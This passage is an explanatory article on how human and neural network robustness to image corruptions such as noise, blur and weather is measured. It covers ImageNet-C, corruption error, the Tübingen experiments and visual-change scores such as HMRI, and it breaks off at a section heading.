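# Human and Neural Network Robustness to Image Corruptions, and Which Corruption Types Are Redundant for Testing

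## What image corruptions are and how robustness to them is measured

An image corruption is a change to a picture's appearance that leaves its content the same and is not designed to fool a model. Common examples are blur from a shaken camera, grain from a dim room and frost on a lens. People can usually still recognise objects in such pictures with little effort, but neural networks, programs that learn to classify images from many labelled examples, often lose much of their accuracy. The difference between human and model performance on the same corrupted images is called the robustness gap. It matters most where a network takes over a visual task from a person, as in driving. The gap is hard to measure because people and networks do not usually take the same tests.

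Researchers usually make corruptions with software. A function takes a clean image and returns a degraded one, and a parameter sets the severity, or how strong the corruption is. The degraded images keep the labels of the clean ones, so such test sets take little work to make. However, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) warn in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that robustness to synthetic corruptions does not always predict robustness to natural ones.

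Image corruptions degrade a picture without changing its correct label, so a corrupted photograph of a bird should still be classified as "bird". Noise changes pixels individually, covering the image in grain, and at high severity only the bird's rough outline is visible. Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which removes the fine structure of the feathers first, then the eye and beak, until the bird is only a soft brown patch against a green background. Weather corruptions put snow, ice crystals or fog between the camera and the bird, or alter the daylight. Digital corruptions mostly imitate what happens to the image file, such as heavy JPEG compression, which breaks the plumage into blocks, and pixelation, which turns the whole bird into coarse squares.

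*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the average probability of a correct answer over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Adversarial robustness is worst-case accuracy, measured after someone has searched for the small pixel changes that most damage a particular model's performance.

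### The ImageNet-C benchmark

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test set, ImageNet-C, based on their definition. They started from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, whose validation set holds 50,000 images that developers keep out of training. They applied 15 corruption functions to each validation image at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the set, or 3.75 million images. Some of the functions are partly random, as real corruptions are, so the fog, for example, differs from image to image.

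| Group | Corruption | Typical cause or effect | AlexNet's mean error (%) | ResNet-50's corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light | 88.6 | 80 |
| Noise | Shot noise | The discrete nature of light | 89.4 | 82 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Bit errors | 92.3 | 83 |
| Blur | Defocus blur | Lens out of focus | 82.0 | 75 |
| Blur | Glass blur | Frosted window or panel | 82.6 | 89 |
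| Blur | Motion blur | Fast camera movement | 78.6 | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | Camera rushing towards the object | 79.8 | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | Snowfall in front of the object | 86.7 | 78 |
| Weather | Frost | Ice crystals on the lens | 82.7 | 75 |
| Weather | Fog | Fog over the scene | 81.9 | 66 |
| Weather | Brightness | Changing daylight | 56.5 | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's colour | 85.3 | 71 |
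| Digital | Elastic transformation | Stretching of small regions | 64.6 | 85 |
| Digital | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | 71.8 | 77 |
| Digital | JPEG | Lossy file compression | 60.7 | 77 |

The benchmark's protocol discourages training on these 15 corruptions, since a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich provide four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), so some later papers count 19.

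The severity scale is the weakest part of the design. Its five levels are fixed parameter values, and level 3 of one corruption does not correspond to level 3 of another. The same value can also affect different images differently. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of brightening, which makes objects harder to see in an already bright image but easier to see in a dark one. The study replaces severity levels with visual change, a score from 0 to 1 for how much visual information a corruption removes.

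At the top of the severity scale, the task may no longer be possible. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the degradation often obscures the object. Human data can show whether an image is unrecognizable or whether only the model fails to recognize it. For example, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) excludes from its benchmark scores every condition in which people averaged below 20% correct, because comparing a model with people who are guessing is uninformative.

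### Corruption error

Raw error rates under different corruptions are hard to combine, since fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of a baseline, the 2012 network AlexNet, on the same images. For a model *f* and a corruption *c*, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

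where *E* is the share of images that a model classifies wrongly at severity *s*. By convention the result appears as a percentage. A score of 100 means as many errors as AlexNet, and lower is better. The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images and ResNet-50, a widely used later network, about 70.9%. Dividing 70.9 by 88.6 gives 0.80, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 80. Under elastic transformation the error rates are 64.6% and about 54.9%, which gives a corruption error of 85. ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes on stretched images than on noisy ones but has a worse corruption error, because AlexNet's error rate is also much lower on stretched images. Corruption error measures progress over a baseline and is a poor guide to which corruption is hardest.

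It also mixes robustness with general accuracy. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 would score better even if corruption raised both error rates equally. To correct for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative corruption error, which subtracts each model's clean error before taking the ratio. For Gaussian noise, this gives (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5), or 104%. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105.0%. It classifies corrupted images more accurately than AlexNet, but corruption reduces its accuracy slightly more.

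Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from this result that supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman". However, they tested no human participants and relied instead on common experience, such as how easily people cope with a new photo filter. They may well be right about mild corruptions, but Geirhos and colleagues object that near-perfect human accuracy can't be assumed on difficult test images, and that most such test sets lack the human data to check.

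The formula works with any baseline, but the choice changes the scores. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models (models that take images and text together) on 49 types of corruption, uses a different reference model, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table above. If the baseline were human performance, a score of 100 would mean human level. But Shen and colleagues point out that a single ratio of summed errors hides cases where a model does better than people over part of the range and worse over the rest.

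Scores on ImageNet-C have improved greatly since 2019. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) lists a score of 31.4 for a large version of DINOv2, a model trained on 142 million images. Part of the improvement may come from models having seen similar corruptions in training. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution (unlike the training images) for models trained on these collections.

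### Giving people and models the same test

ImageNet-C is impractical for testing people because its 1,000 categories include over a hundred breeds of dog, which most people cannot name. The usual solution is the forced-choice task introduced in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), which has 16 categories: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard). Psychologists call these entry-level categories, meaning the names people give to things unprompted. For example, most people shown a German shepherd will say "dog".

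The team used WordNet, a lexical database that records which categories include others, to connect these names with ImageNet. For example, a German shepherd is a kind of dog, so its images count as dogs. The team kept 16 categories that were unambiguous and had enough pictures. These categories cover 227 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

A model trained on ImageNet produces 1,000 probabilities, which the experimenter has to convert into one of 16 answers. The experimenter ignores all classes except the 227 that belong to the 16 categories. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities within each category and took the category with the highest total as the model's answer. In 2021 they averaged the probabilities instead, which can change the answer. Suppose a model assigns 0.002 to each of 100 dog breeds, 0.10 to one of two elephant classes and 0 to the other. The totals are 0.20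 for dog and 0.10 for elephant, so summing gives "dog". The averages are 0.002 for dog and 0.05 for elephant, so averaging gives "elephant".

Averaging is better justified. Training on 1,000 equally common classes in effect biases a model toward dogs, because so many of the classes are dogs. In the experiment, however, the 16 categories are equally likely. Dividing each category's total by its number of classes, which gives the average, corrects for this difference. Retraining the model's final layer to give 16 answers would also work, but it requires choices about data and settings that could bias the comparison.

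The 2018 experiments also controlled timing. Observers looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, saw the image for 200 milliseconds and a noise mask for another 200, and then had 1,500 milliseconds to click on a category. The image was shown briefly because a standard network passes an image through its layers once, from input to output, whereas the brain has many feedback connections that let later stages of processing influence earlier ones. A short presentation limits this feedback. The mask, a pattern of random noise with roughly the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a natural photograph, interrupts processing that would otherwise continue after the image disappears.

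Observers had to choose a category for every image because a network always gives an answer. They were told to guess when unsure, and random guessing would be correct one time in 16, or 6.25%. Missed responses counted as errors and made up 1.91% of trials on average, according to the supplement to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. No observer saw the same image twice within an experiment, so they could not rely on memory of a clearer version.

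The task has become a standard. Shen and colleagues ran it online with the same 200-millisecond exposure, and *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) still uses the roughly 83,000 human trials from 2018. Sixteen-way accuracy is more lenient than ImageNet-C's, since mistaking one terrier for another no longer counts as an error, so figures from the two tests should not be compared directly. The short exposure also deliberately handicaps people, which matters when a model outperforms them. Li and colleagues used 16 partly different categories and let people look for 2.5 seconds, so their human scores measure something somewhat different.

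### Two meanings of "redundant"

Each added corruption requires more human trials and model runs, so it would be useful to know which ones testers could leave out. Researchers have studied this question in two ways, and their answers are easy to confuse.

Two corruptions are redundant for human measurement when they affect human performance so similarly that human data for one can serve for the other. Shen and colleagues report this for Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise, and separately for a group of five blurs. Two corruptions are redundant for model testing when models' scores on one largely predict their scores on the other. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, look for such pairs with an overlap score from 0 to 1, which measures how far training on each corruption makes a model robust to the other.

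Two corruptions are redundant for measuring humans if the average person performs equally well on both. They are redundant for testing models if a model's score on one can be predicted from its score on the other, even if the two scores differ. Suppose three models score 80, 60 and 40% on corruption A and 70, 50 and 30% on corruption B. Each model scores 10 points lower on B, so the models need only one test, even if people score 90% on A and 60% on B and need a separate experiment for each. If people instead score 85% on both, while the same models score 45, 75 and 50% on B, one human experiment is enough but the models need both tests.

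Corruptions that look similar to people can affect a network differently. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but when Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise in 2018 and tested it on uniform noise, its accuracy was at chance. The similarity to people is an informal judgment, because they collected no human data on salt-and-pepper noise. The result also does not extend to every pair of noises, since Laugros and colleagues found strong overlap among the three noises in ImageNet-C.

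Noise and blur seem to overlap more for models than for people. In the data of Shen and colleagues, they form separate groups for people, with accuracy dropping at different points for each as visual change increases. For models, Laugros and colleagues found significant overlap between noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression, all of which damage fine texture. A tester might therefore drop some of these corruptions for models but still need human measurements for both noise and blur.

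## Laboratory experiments from 2017 to 2021

By 2017 the best networks made fewer errors than people on clean ImageNet photographs. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) tested whether networks would keep this lead on blurred and noisy images. Blur and noise remove information, so any observer will lose some accuracy, and the study tested whether networks would lose more than people.

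### Blur and noise

For their first experiment, Dodge and Karam recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to sort photographs into ten dog breeds. They chose dog breeds to make the task difficult. Participants studied 25 example pictures of each breed, could look at the examples again while answering, and had unlimited time. They averaged 92.9% correct on clean images, excluding one person who scored 8%.

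The three convolutional networks were VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50, all strong classifiers for their time. Convolutional networks pass an image through many layers of small filters that respond to local patterns. All three had been trained on ImageNet, and Dodge and Karam gave each a new final layer for the ten breeds. They also fine-tuned (further trained) copies of the networks on a mix of clean and degraded images.

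People were much more accurate than the original networks under both corruptions, and fine-tuning closed only part of the gap. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, whereas the networks lost it faster under noise. Both faced the same severities, so the choice of severities can't explain this reversal. A test of blur alone would have underestimated the gap for noise.

Dodge and Karam also compared the mistakes that people and networks made. They tabulated how often each observer mistook one breed for another, excluding correct answers, and found little correlation between the human and network tables. At low severities the correlation is unreliable because people made so few mistakes. At high severities the original networks assigned almost every image to one or two breeds, which alone would make their mistakes unlike those of people.

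Dodge and Karam showed participants each test image at its highest severity first. If participants named the breed correctly, the image also counted as correct at all lower severities. Otherwise, they saw a milder version later. This order saved trials and prevented people from recognising a noisy picture they had already seen clean, but its weakness was that it gave people repeated chances to guess. A person guessing at random among ten breeds would score 10% at the highest severity and about 41% at the lowest of five, because a correct guess at any of the five would count. The networks went through the same sequence, but a network that gives the same wrong answer every time does not benefit from the extra attempts. Part of the human lead at the milder severities may therefore come from the procedure.

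Later that year, Dodge and Karam's *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017) moved the test into a laboratory. Eight people saw each picture for only 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, and chose among eight easy animal categories such as elephant, butterfly and llama. They scored 99.3% on clean images. Under blur and noise, they again did far better than VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned networks came close to people at most severities but fell behind at the highest.

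People therefore do not need a long look at the image to outperform the networks. It is unclear how much the short exposure reduced their lead, because the second experiment also used easier categories. Dodge and Karam note that networks could perhaps recognise some of these animals by colour alone. They also showed no mask after the image, which weakens the time limit. Dodge and Karam (2019) returned to the comparison in a journal article, *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions*.

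### Twelve manipulations

A group at the University of Tübingen began a larger series of experiments at about the same time. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) reported the first part in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. They used the 16-category task with a 200-millisecond exposure and a mask, and tested AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, which were published between 2012 and 2014.

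The clearest result from these experiments concerns uniform noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount between −*w* and *w*, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The noise width *w* measures its strength.

| Observer | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 (%) | Noise width at which accuracy is about 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 | 0.10 |
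| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 | 0.06 |

VGG-16 was 9 points more accurate than people on images without noise but 31 points less accurate at a noise width of 0.1. People tolerated 3.5 to 6 times as much noise as the networks before their accuracy fell to the same level (last column).

The group's 2018 paper, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the work to 12 manipulations and 82,880 human trials. Five or six people took part in each experiment, except the greyscale test, which had three. The study kept GoogLeNet and replaced the other two networks with the newer VGG-19 and ResNet-152. All three were trained on ImageNet, without special training on the manipulations.

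| Manipulation | Effect on the image | Human lead in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes colour | About none |
| Opponent colours | Replaces each colour with its opposite at the same brightness | About none |
| Low contrast | Moves all pixels towards mid-grey | Small |
| Phase noise | Randomly shifts the light and dark waves that make up the image | Small |
| Power equalisation | Gives every image the same mix of coarse and fine detail | Small |
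| Uniform noise | Adds a random amount to each pixel | Larger |
| Low-pass filtering | Blurs the image, keeping only coarse structure | Larger |
| High-pass filtering | Keeps only fine structure such as edges | Larger |
| Rotation | Turns the image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees | Larger |
| Eidolon I, II and III | Displaces parts of the image, with three degrees of local order | Larger |

Dodge and Karam had suggested that convolutional filters may detect texture, which noise hides. That would fit the results for noise and blur, and the nearly equal performance of people and networks on colour changes, which leave texture intact. It does not explain why rotation, which also preserves texture, impaired networks more than people.

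The size of the gap between people and networks also depends on the task. *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, a 2021 study, tested people and three convolutional networks on categorising natural scenes instead of objects. It estimated how much degradation brought each one's accuracy down to a set level. People tolerated more low-pass filtering, high-pass filtering and phase scrambling than any of the networks. Their lead was larger for phase scrambling, where the human threshold was 58.4 and the networks' thresholds were 37.0 to 43.1, than for low-pass filtering. In the earlier tests with objects, phase noise had produced one of the smaller human leads.

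Geirhos and colleagues used the eidolons to argue against the idea that people outperform networks because they have seen fog, snow and dim rooms all their lives. At one intermediate strength, people recognised 75.3% of these images and the networks averaged 38.3%, although hardly anyone can have seen such pictures before. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the makers of the eidolon software designed it to imitate how objects appear at the edge of the visual field, and people have a lifetime of experience with that.

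### Drift towards favourite categories

As the signal weakened, the networks increasingly chose a few categories whatever the image showed, while people who could no longer make out the object spread their guesses over the 16 categories. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92.3% of images and GoogLeNet for 85.7%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5%.

Geirhos and colleagues measured this drift with the entropy of the answers,

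$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that go to category *i*. An observer who uses all 16 categories equally often has an entropy of 4 bits, and one who always gives the same answer has an entropy of 0. The test images were evenly divided among the categories, so a perfect observer would also score 4 bits. AlexNet's 92.3% for "bottle" leaves at most about 0.7 bits, even if the remaining answers were spread evenly. At a noise width of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet came close to 0.

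The networks' favoured categories did not follow the training frequencies, although defaulting to the most common category would be reasonable when the object is unrecognisable. The favoured categories also changed with the manipulation. ResNet-152 answered almost only "bottle" under strong uniform noise, but "dog" or "bird" under phase noise. The 2018 scoring rule was biased towards dogs and may have encouraged the "dog" answers, but it can't explain the "bottle" answers, because "bottle" covers far fewer classes.

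The supplement to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* reports that the networks' probabilities became more concentrated again at some of the highest levels of noise and eidolon distortion, so the networks were not merely unsure. The group also flattened ResNet-50's probabilities and picked its answers at random in proportion to them, with enough flattening to make the answers as varied as people's. At a noise width of 0.1, this reduced its accuracy to below 10%, against about 75% for people. The drift is therefore a symptom of lost information about the object, which varying the answers does not restore.

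Geirhos and colleagues speculated that the cause is that a network treats noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. They did not test this. In the 2018 study, networks trained directly on a manipulation outperformed people on it, but rarely on others.

### The accuracy gap closes

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues in Tübingen repeated their human experiments, collecting 85,120 trials from 90 participants, and tested a much wider range of models. They kept the 12 manipulations and added five sets of images with altered style or less detail: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs repainted in the style of a painting, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

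The 52 models differed in training method, architecture and amount of training data. Twenty-four were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet's labels. Others were trained on images without labels (self-supervised learning), on images altered to mislead them (adversarial training), or, in the case of OpenAI's CLIP, on images paired with text. Five were vision transformers, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image to each other from the first layer. Training sets ranged from about 1 million to nearly 1 billion images.

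| Model | Training images | Mean accuracy on the 17 sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student (convolutional) | 300 million | 82.9 |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 14 million | 73.3 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 400 million | 70.8 |
| ViT-L (vision transformer) | 1 million | 70.6 |
| SWSL ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7 |
| SimCLR ResNet-50, four times as wide | 1 million | 67.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1 million | 58.4 |
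| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9 |
| VGG-19 | 1 million | 54.6 |
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4 |

The ViT-L model trained on 14 million images reached 73.3% accuracy, already higher than the average person, and Noisy Student was well ahead. The best models now beat people on 11 of the 12 manipulations from 2018 and on the repainted photographs. People still did better on the twelfth manipulation, low-pass filtering (blur), and on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and the images with conflicting shape and texture. Even models with human-level accuracy tended to fail on different images than people did.

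Geirhos and colleagues credited the progress mainly to larger training sets. In a regression across the 52 models, training on more data than standard ImageNet predicted higher accuracy, while architecture had no significant effect of its own. ResNet-50 reached 55.9% accuracy when trained on ImageNet alone and 67.7% when trained on 940 million images. Geirhos (2022) wrote in *Do machines see like humans?* that the team had not expected the amount of data to matter more than the type of model.

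The table also shows that networks can become more robust without more training data. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, reached the same 67.7% with a wider network trained on about 1 million images. The team attributed SimCLR's robustness to the random crops, colour changes and blur it applies to training images, because networks trained with labels and the same alterations did equally well. ViT-L gained less than 3 points from 14 times as much data. Adversarial training, which prepares networks to resist small, deliberately chosen changes, evidently does little for robustness to ordinary corruptions. Two versions of ResNet-50 with mild adversarial training scored 55.1% and 54.7%, against 54.5% for the corresponding network without it, and the most strongly trained version fell to 50.1%.

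The reason more data helps is also uncertain. A network may learn more general features from a larger dataset, or the dataset may simply contain more corrupted images. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP's training data was unlikely to include many of their exact distortions, such as eidolons, but likely to include more greyscale and low-contrast images than other models' training data. Success on eidolons is therefore better evidence of general robustness than success on greyscale images.

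*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reuses the human data from 14 of the 17 sets, comparing them with 31 models that include convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models.

### Strengths and limits of the design

The Tübingen experiments controlled conditions that an online study can't. In 2021, participants passed an eyesight test, then sat in a darkened room 107 centimetres from a calibrated monitor. These controls matter most for manipulations such as low contrast, where a dim or badly adjusted screen could hide the object. In 2018, storing the low-contrast images without JPEG compression raised human accuracy by 2.68 points on average. The networks improved too, but small differences between people and models on low contrast should be interpreted cautiously.

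This control limited the number of observers. Geirhos and colleagues defend this as a "small-N design", in which a few people each complete many trials. In the 2018 noise experiment, each of five observers judged 160 images at each severity, or 800 in total. For an accuracy near 50%, that gives a standard error of about 1.8 points, much smaller than the gap of 31 points. However, the standard error covers only chance variation between trials, and five students in their twenties, one of them an author of the study, give little information about how much people in general differ. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, another study from 2021, tested 20 people on two kinds of noise, but most experiments on the 12 manipulations in Tübingen had four to six observers.

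In 2021 everyone in an experiment saw the same images, rather than a different selection each as in 2018, so the group could check whether people and models failed on the same ones. But the human averages come from fewer people, only four for each of the 12 manipulations, and from fewer different images than before.

A 200-millisecond exposure puts people at a disadvantage, and so does mixing all severities at random, since observers usually do better when trials of the same difficulty are grouped. These conditions make the human lead in 2018 more convincing and the models' lead in 2021 less so. Geirhos and colleagues accept that people might score higher with more time. Even then, the models' progress would stand, because the human task had hardly changed since 2018. Li and colleagues later also found that the best models matched or beat the best people, although on different corruptions.

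The fixed severities are a more serious problem for comparing corruptions with each other. People and networks perform similarly on intact images and when neither can recognise anything, so the gap appears only in between. An experiment with many levels in that middle range will find a larger average gap than one with few. Under uniform noise, human accuracy fell from about 75% at a width of 0.1 to about 17% at 0.6, and the group tested only two widths in between. The "small" lead on contrast and the "larger" one on noise therefore depend partly on which levels the group chose.

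## Crowdsourced measurement across the full range of severity

Shen and colleagues tested people and models over the whole range of severity, from an intact image to one with no visible information left, so that the measured gap between them would not depend on which severities were chosen. They also measured severity by the corruption's effect on the image instead of by the software setting. They concluded that people's lead over models in robustness is larger than earlier studies had found.

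### Why a parameter is a poor measure of severity

A parameter describes what the software does to the pixels, which is only loosely related to what people see. The same brightening setting, for example, can affect two images differently. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, add that some functions have several parameters, and the effect of a small change to one can be small or large depending on the others.

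Equal steps of a parameter also may not look equal. In ImageNet-C's shot noise and impulse noise, the amount of noise grows exponentially with the parameter, so a randomly chosen setting rarely produces a lightly degraded image. Corruption names don't reliably indicate severity either, because two software libraries can each offer a "Gaussian blur" with levels 1 to 5 and blur the same photograph by different amounts.

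Measuring pixel changes directly does not solve the problem. The usual measure, mean squared error, averages the squared change over all pixels. Slightly brightening the whole picture can produce the same mean squared error as adding noise, although only the noise makes details harder to see.

### Visual change

Hu and colleagues drew on existing research into how people perceive degraded images. Engineers who design cameras and compression methods use image-quality measures to predict how good an image will look to viewers. Sheikh and Bovik published one such measure, Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), in 2006. VIF compares a degraded image with the original and estimates what share of the original's information a viewer can still extract.

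VIF first splits both images into components, each of which holds detail of a particular size and orientation. It then treats the corruption as doing two things to each component: weakening the signal and adding random noise. The viewer's visual system adds some noise of its own, so even a perfect picture provides a limited amount of information. For a single component, the ratio is

$$\text{VIF} = \frac{\log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{g^2\sigma^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_n^2}\right)}{\log_2\left(1 + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)}$$

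where *σ*² is the strength (variance) of the original signal, *g* is the factor by which the corruption multiplies the signal, *σ*ᵥ² is the noise that the corruption adds and *σ*ₙ² is the noise in the visual system. The full measure adds up the information over all components and places in the image before dividing.

Suppose the signal has a variance of 15 and the visual noise a variance of 1. The denominator is then log₂(1 + 15), or 4. A corruption that adds noise with a variance of 4 reduces the numerator to log₂(1 + 15/5), or 2, so VIF is 0.5. A corruption that adds no noise but cuts the signal's variance to a fifth reduces the numerator to log₂(1 + 3), or 2, so VIF is again 0.5. VIF can therefore use the same scale for noise, which mainly adds randomness, and blur, which mainly weakens fine detail.

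A corruption can also strengthen the signal, as when software raises the contrast of a dull photograph, and VIF then rises above 1. Visual change counts such improvements as no change:

$$\Delta_v = \max(0,\ 1 - \text{VIF})$$

Visual change ranges from 0 for an intact image to 1 for an image that has lost all of its visual information. In Shen and colleagues' frost examples, a barely noticeable amount scores 0.005, a heavier layer 0.71 and a very heavy one 0.96. Hu and colleagues had also set the score to 0 whenever a second quality measure indicated that viewers would not notice the change, but Shen and colleagues dropped this rule.

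VIF agrees well with people's ratings of picture quality, but a picture can look bad and still be easy to recognise. Hu and colleagues asked people whether photographs contained a car and estimated the visual change at which accuracy began to fall. It was 0.98 for defocus blur but only 0.48 for colour jitter, which randomly alters an image's colours. Corruptions that cause the same visual change can therefore differ in difficulty. This matters little when comparing a person and a model on the same corruption, since both are on the same scale, but it makes comparisons between corruptions less certain.

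The VIF formula also limits which corruptions the method can handle, because it compares the two images place by place. It suits changes that weaken the signal or add noise locally, but not rotation or stretching, which move parts of the image elsewhere. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict their method to pixel-level corruptions. Glass blur is a borderline case because ImageNet-C's function swaps neighbouring pixels as well as blurring them. Newer quality measures based on neural networks cover more kinds of change, but which changes they can handle depends on their training data in ways that are hard to predict. It would also be awkward to use one neural network to set the scale for comparing people with other networks.

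### From test images to a robustness score

Shen and colleagues define visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR) as average performance over the whole range of visual change, with every part of the range counting equally. For accuracy, this is

$$R_a = \int_0^1 P(\text{correct} \mid \Delta_v = v)\, dv$$

which is the area under a curve of accuracy against visual change. A second version, *R*ₚ, replaces accuracy with prediction consistency, or whether an observer gives the same answer before and after the corruption. Consistency needs no correct labels, so developers can also measure it on images from actual use, where labels are often missing.

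Estimating the area for a model takes six steps:

1. Draw a random image and a random parameter value, with all values in the function's range equally likely.
2. Corrupt the image and compute its visual change.
3. Sort the result into one of 40 bins of visual change and record whether the model's answer was correct.
4. Repeat this for 50,000 images, then compute the accuracy in each bin that has enough images.
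5. Fit a smooth curve, called a monotonic spline, that can fall or stay level but never rise as visual change increases.
6. Calculate the area under the curve.

Random parameters spread images unevenly over the bins. Bins with too many images do not bias the score, because the method computes accuracy within each bin before combining them, but bins with few images give less precise estimates. The spline interpolates across empty bins. The accuracy curve starts at the model's known accuracy on clean images, and a model's consistency curve starts at 1, since an ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same image.

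In the human data, accuracy declined slowly at first and then much faster after a turning point, so the location of that point largely determines the score. For example, if an observer's accuracy stays at 95% up to a visual change of 0.8 and then falls in a straight line to chance (6.25%) at 1, the area under the curve is 0.86, with 0.76 from the level part and about 0.10 from the decline. If the decline starts at 0.6 instead, the area is 0.77.

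### Comparing a model's curve with people's

Since a single ratio of errors would hide where people are ahead and where the model is, Shen and colleagues use two scores. Let *Aʰ* be the area under the human curve and *Aᵐ* the area under the model's. The human lead, *Aʰ*⁻*ᵐ*, is the area between the curves wherever people are ahead, and the model's lead, *Aᵐ*⁻*ʰ*, is the area between them wherever the model is ahead. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) are

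$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{A^{h-m}}{A^{h}} \qquad\qquad \text{MRSI} = \frac{A^{m-h}}{A^{m}}$$

HMRI is the share of human performance that the model reproduces. It reaches 1 only if the model is at least as good as the average person at every degree of visual change. MRSI is the share of the area under the model's curve that lies above the human curve, and is 0 if the model never outperforms people.

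For example, suppose people are 90% correct over the first four-fifths of the range and 40% correct over the rest, while a model is 80% and 50% correct. The areas are 0.80 for people and 0.74 for the model. The human lead is 0.08, so HMRI is 0.90, and the model's lead is 0.02, so MRSI is about 0.03. The model is less accurate overall and at most severities, but more accurate on the most degraded images.

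The two scores also make it possible to work out the human area from a model's results. The area that lies under both curves equals *Aʰ* × HMRI, and it also equals *Aᵐ* × (1 − MRSI). Setting these equal gives

$$A^h = \frac{A^m\,(1 - \text{MRSI})}{\text{HMRI}}$$

Under median blur, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, a standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy area of 0.532, an HMRI of 0.635 and an MRSI of 0. The human accuracy area is therefore 0.532 / 0.635, or about 0.84. The same calculation works for the preprint's other results for this network and for SIN, a ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings.

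| Corruption | Model | Model's accuracy area | HMRI | MRSI | Implied human area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | ResNet-50 | 0.532 | 0.635 | 0.000 | 0.84 |
| Median blur | SIN | 0.522 | 0.624 | 0.000 | 0.84 |
| Glass blur | ResNet-50 | 0.468 | 0.569 | 0.003 | 0.82 |
| Glass blur | SIN | 0.334 | 0.407 | 0.000 | 0.82 |
| Frost | ResNet-50 | 0.429 | 0.521 | 0.011 | 0.81 |
| Frost | SIN | 0.423 | 0.512 | 0.015 | 0.81 |

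The figures for both networks imply the same human area for each corruption, as they should if the figures are sound. People scored almost equally on all three corruptions, while ResNet-50's area ranged from 0.43 to 0.53. The network scores are from before Shen and colleagues retrained the two networks on their own corrupted images, which improved both.

Like corruption error, HMRI does not separate robustness from general accuracy. An MRSI of 0 under median blur means that ResNet-50 was not measurably more accurate than people at any severity, even on nearly intact images. This is surprising because *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, which reanalyses the Tübingen data, found that models typically exceed human accuracy on images with little or no distortion. The images, the participants or the conversion of 1,000 classes into 16 categories may explain why the results differ. Whatever the cause,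 part of the gap in the table may be unrelated to corruption.

### The human experiment

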